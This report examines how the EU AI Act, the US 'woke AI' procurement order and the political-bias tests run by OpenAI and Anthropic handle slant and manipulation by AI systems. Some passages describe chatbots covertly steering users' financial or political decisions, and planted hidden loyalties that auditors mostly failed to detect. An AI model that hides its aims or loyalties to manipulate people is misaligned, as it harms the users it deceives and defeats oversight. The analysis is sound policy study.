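Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) summarizes the main duties. Companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with one, and must add machine-readable marks to the content their systems generate. Organizations that use AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed.

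These duties concern a text's origin, not its slant or purpose. For chatbots, the law requires roughly the label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found had no effect in their experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors but don't currently cover chatbots.

According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), a newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if an editor has reviewed its substance and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking, but the guidelines don't require the editor to check for balance. An accurate article that leaves out one side entirely could therefore appear without a label.

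A news summary that only the person who asked for it can see doesn't count as published, so it needs no visible label either. This probably applies to the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied. But a website that posts AI-written articles about EU policy without human review must label them. CopyCop's sites would fit that description if they covered such subjects, but their operators invent journalists to make the articles look human-written.

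The duties are already law, and the guidelines explain how the Commission interprets them. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, said that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on November 5, says that the Commission has adopted them. The page offers 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all except Romanian.

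Providers of systems that were on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban covers a system only if it meets several conditions at once. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and these must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Under the Act, the distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

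The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. However, the ban's other conditions still exclude most of the slanted text that researchers have studied. A slightly slanted history summary, for example, does not obviously lead to any decision, let alone a harmful one.

A chatbot that hid its commercial interest and steered people into a worse investment fund would be a stronger candidate, because the loss is measurable. Covert political persuasion is harder to classify because the chatbot may use accurate facts, and a court would have to decide whether hiding its aim was deceptive and whether a changed vote was a significant harm. A lower threshold would catch more manipulation but could also make ordinary campaigning illegal.

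### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

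The exception allows open slant but not hidden slant. An official could still ask a model for a one-sided speech, but a vendor could not sell agencies a model that secretly praised a chosen company or politician. The word "intentionally" means the neutrality principle doesn't clearly cover latent slant from ordinary training data. The order also covers only what agencies buy, so a company can sell a slanted model to other customers.

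In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on how to apply the order. The office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Agencies have to ask vendors for documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy, and users need a way to report output that breaks the principles. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing material such as their system prompts or test results, and is meant to avoid making them hand over the model's weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

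The main objection is that the order takes a side while requiring neutrality. Its chief example of ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it calls destructive, and it gives no comparable example from the right. A vendor could reasonably conclude that the safest model is one that agrees with the administration. Another president could also use the same wording with a different example.

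Governments routinely set conditions for what they buy, and supporters of the order have some evidence, such as the liberal framing of GPT-4o's default history summaries. But the order forbids intentional slant, and that framing doesn't show that a developer intended it.

Intent is also hard to check from outside. Auditors looking for loyalties planted in a model found almost nothing when they didn't know whose name to look for, so an agency that only prompted the model would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty. Documents from the vendor would help more, but only if they were complete and accurate.

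### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Both companies published tests of political slant in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions of each ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in their wording. A model then graded the answers for five faults:

- stating a political opinion as its own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's slant
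- dismissing the user's view
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than its earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Most users' questions have nothing to do with politics, so judging how the model handles political subjects would require the rate among political questions alone.

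Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same task, such as a persuasive essay, from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and helpful.

| Model | Pairs graded as even-handed |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

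The companies have since released newer models, so these scores don't describe what people use in December 2026. The scores also depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well on Anthropic's pairs, but in Kennedy and colleagues' test it followed requests for left-wing summaries more reliably than requests for right-wing ones. A model can put equal effort into both sides' essays and still write more cautiously for one side.

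Each company chose its own definition of neutrality and used its own model to grade answers. This makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but Feroz and Kunst's experiments show how far a model's bias ratings can differ from a reader's. The companies could also have people from both sides apply Stray's equal-approval test to a sample of the same prompts, and publish the results next to the model's grades.
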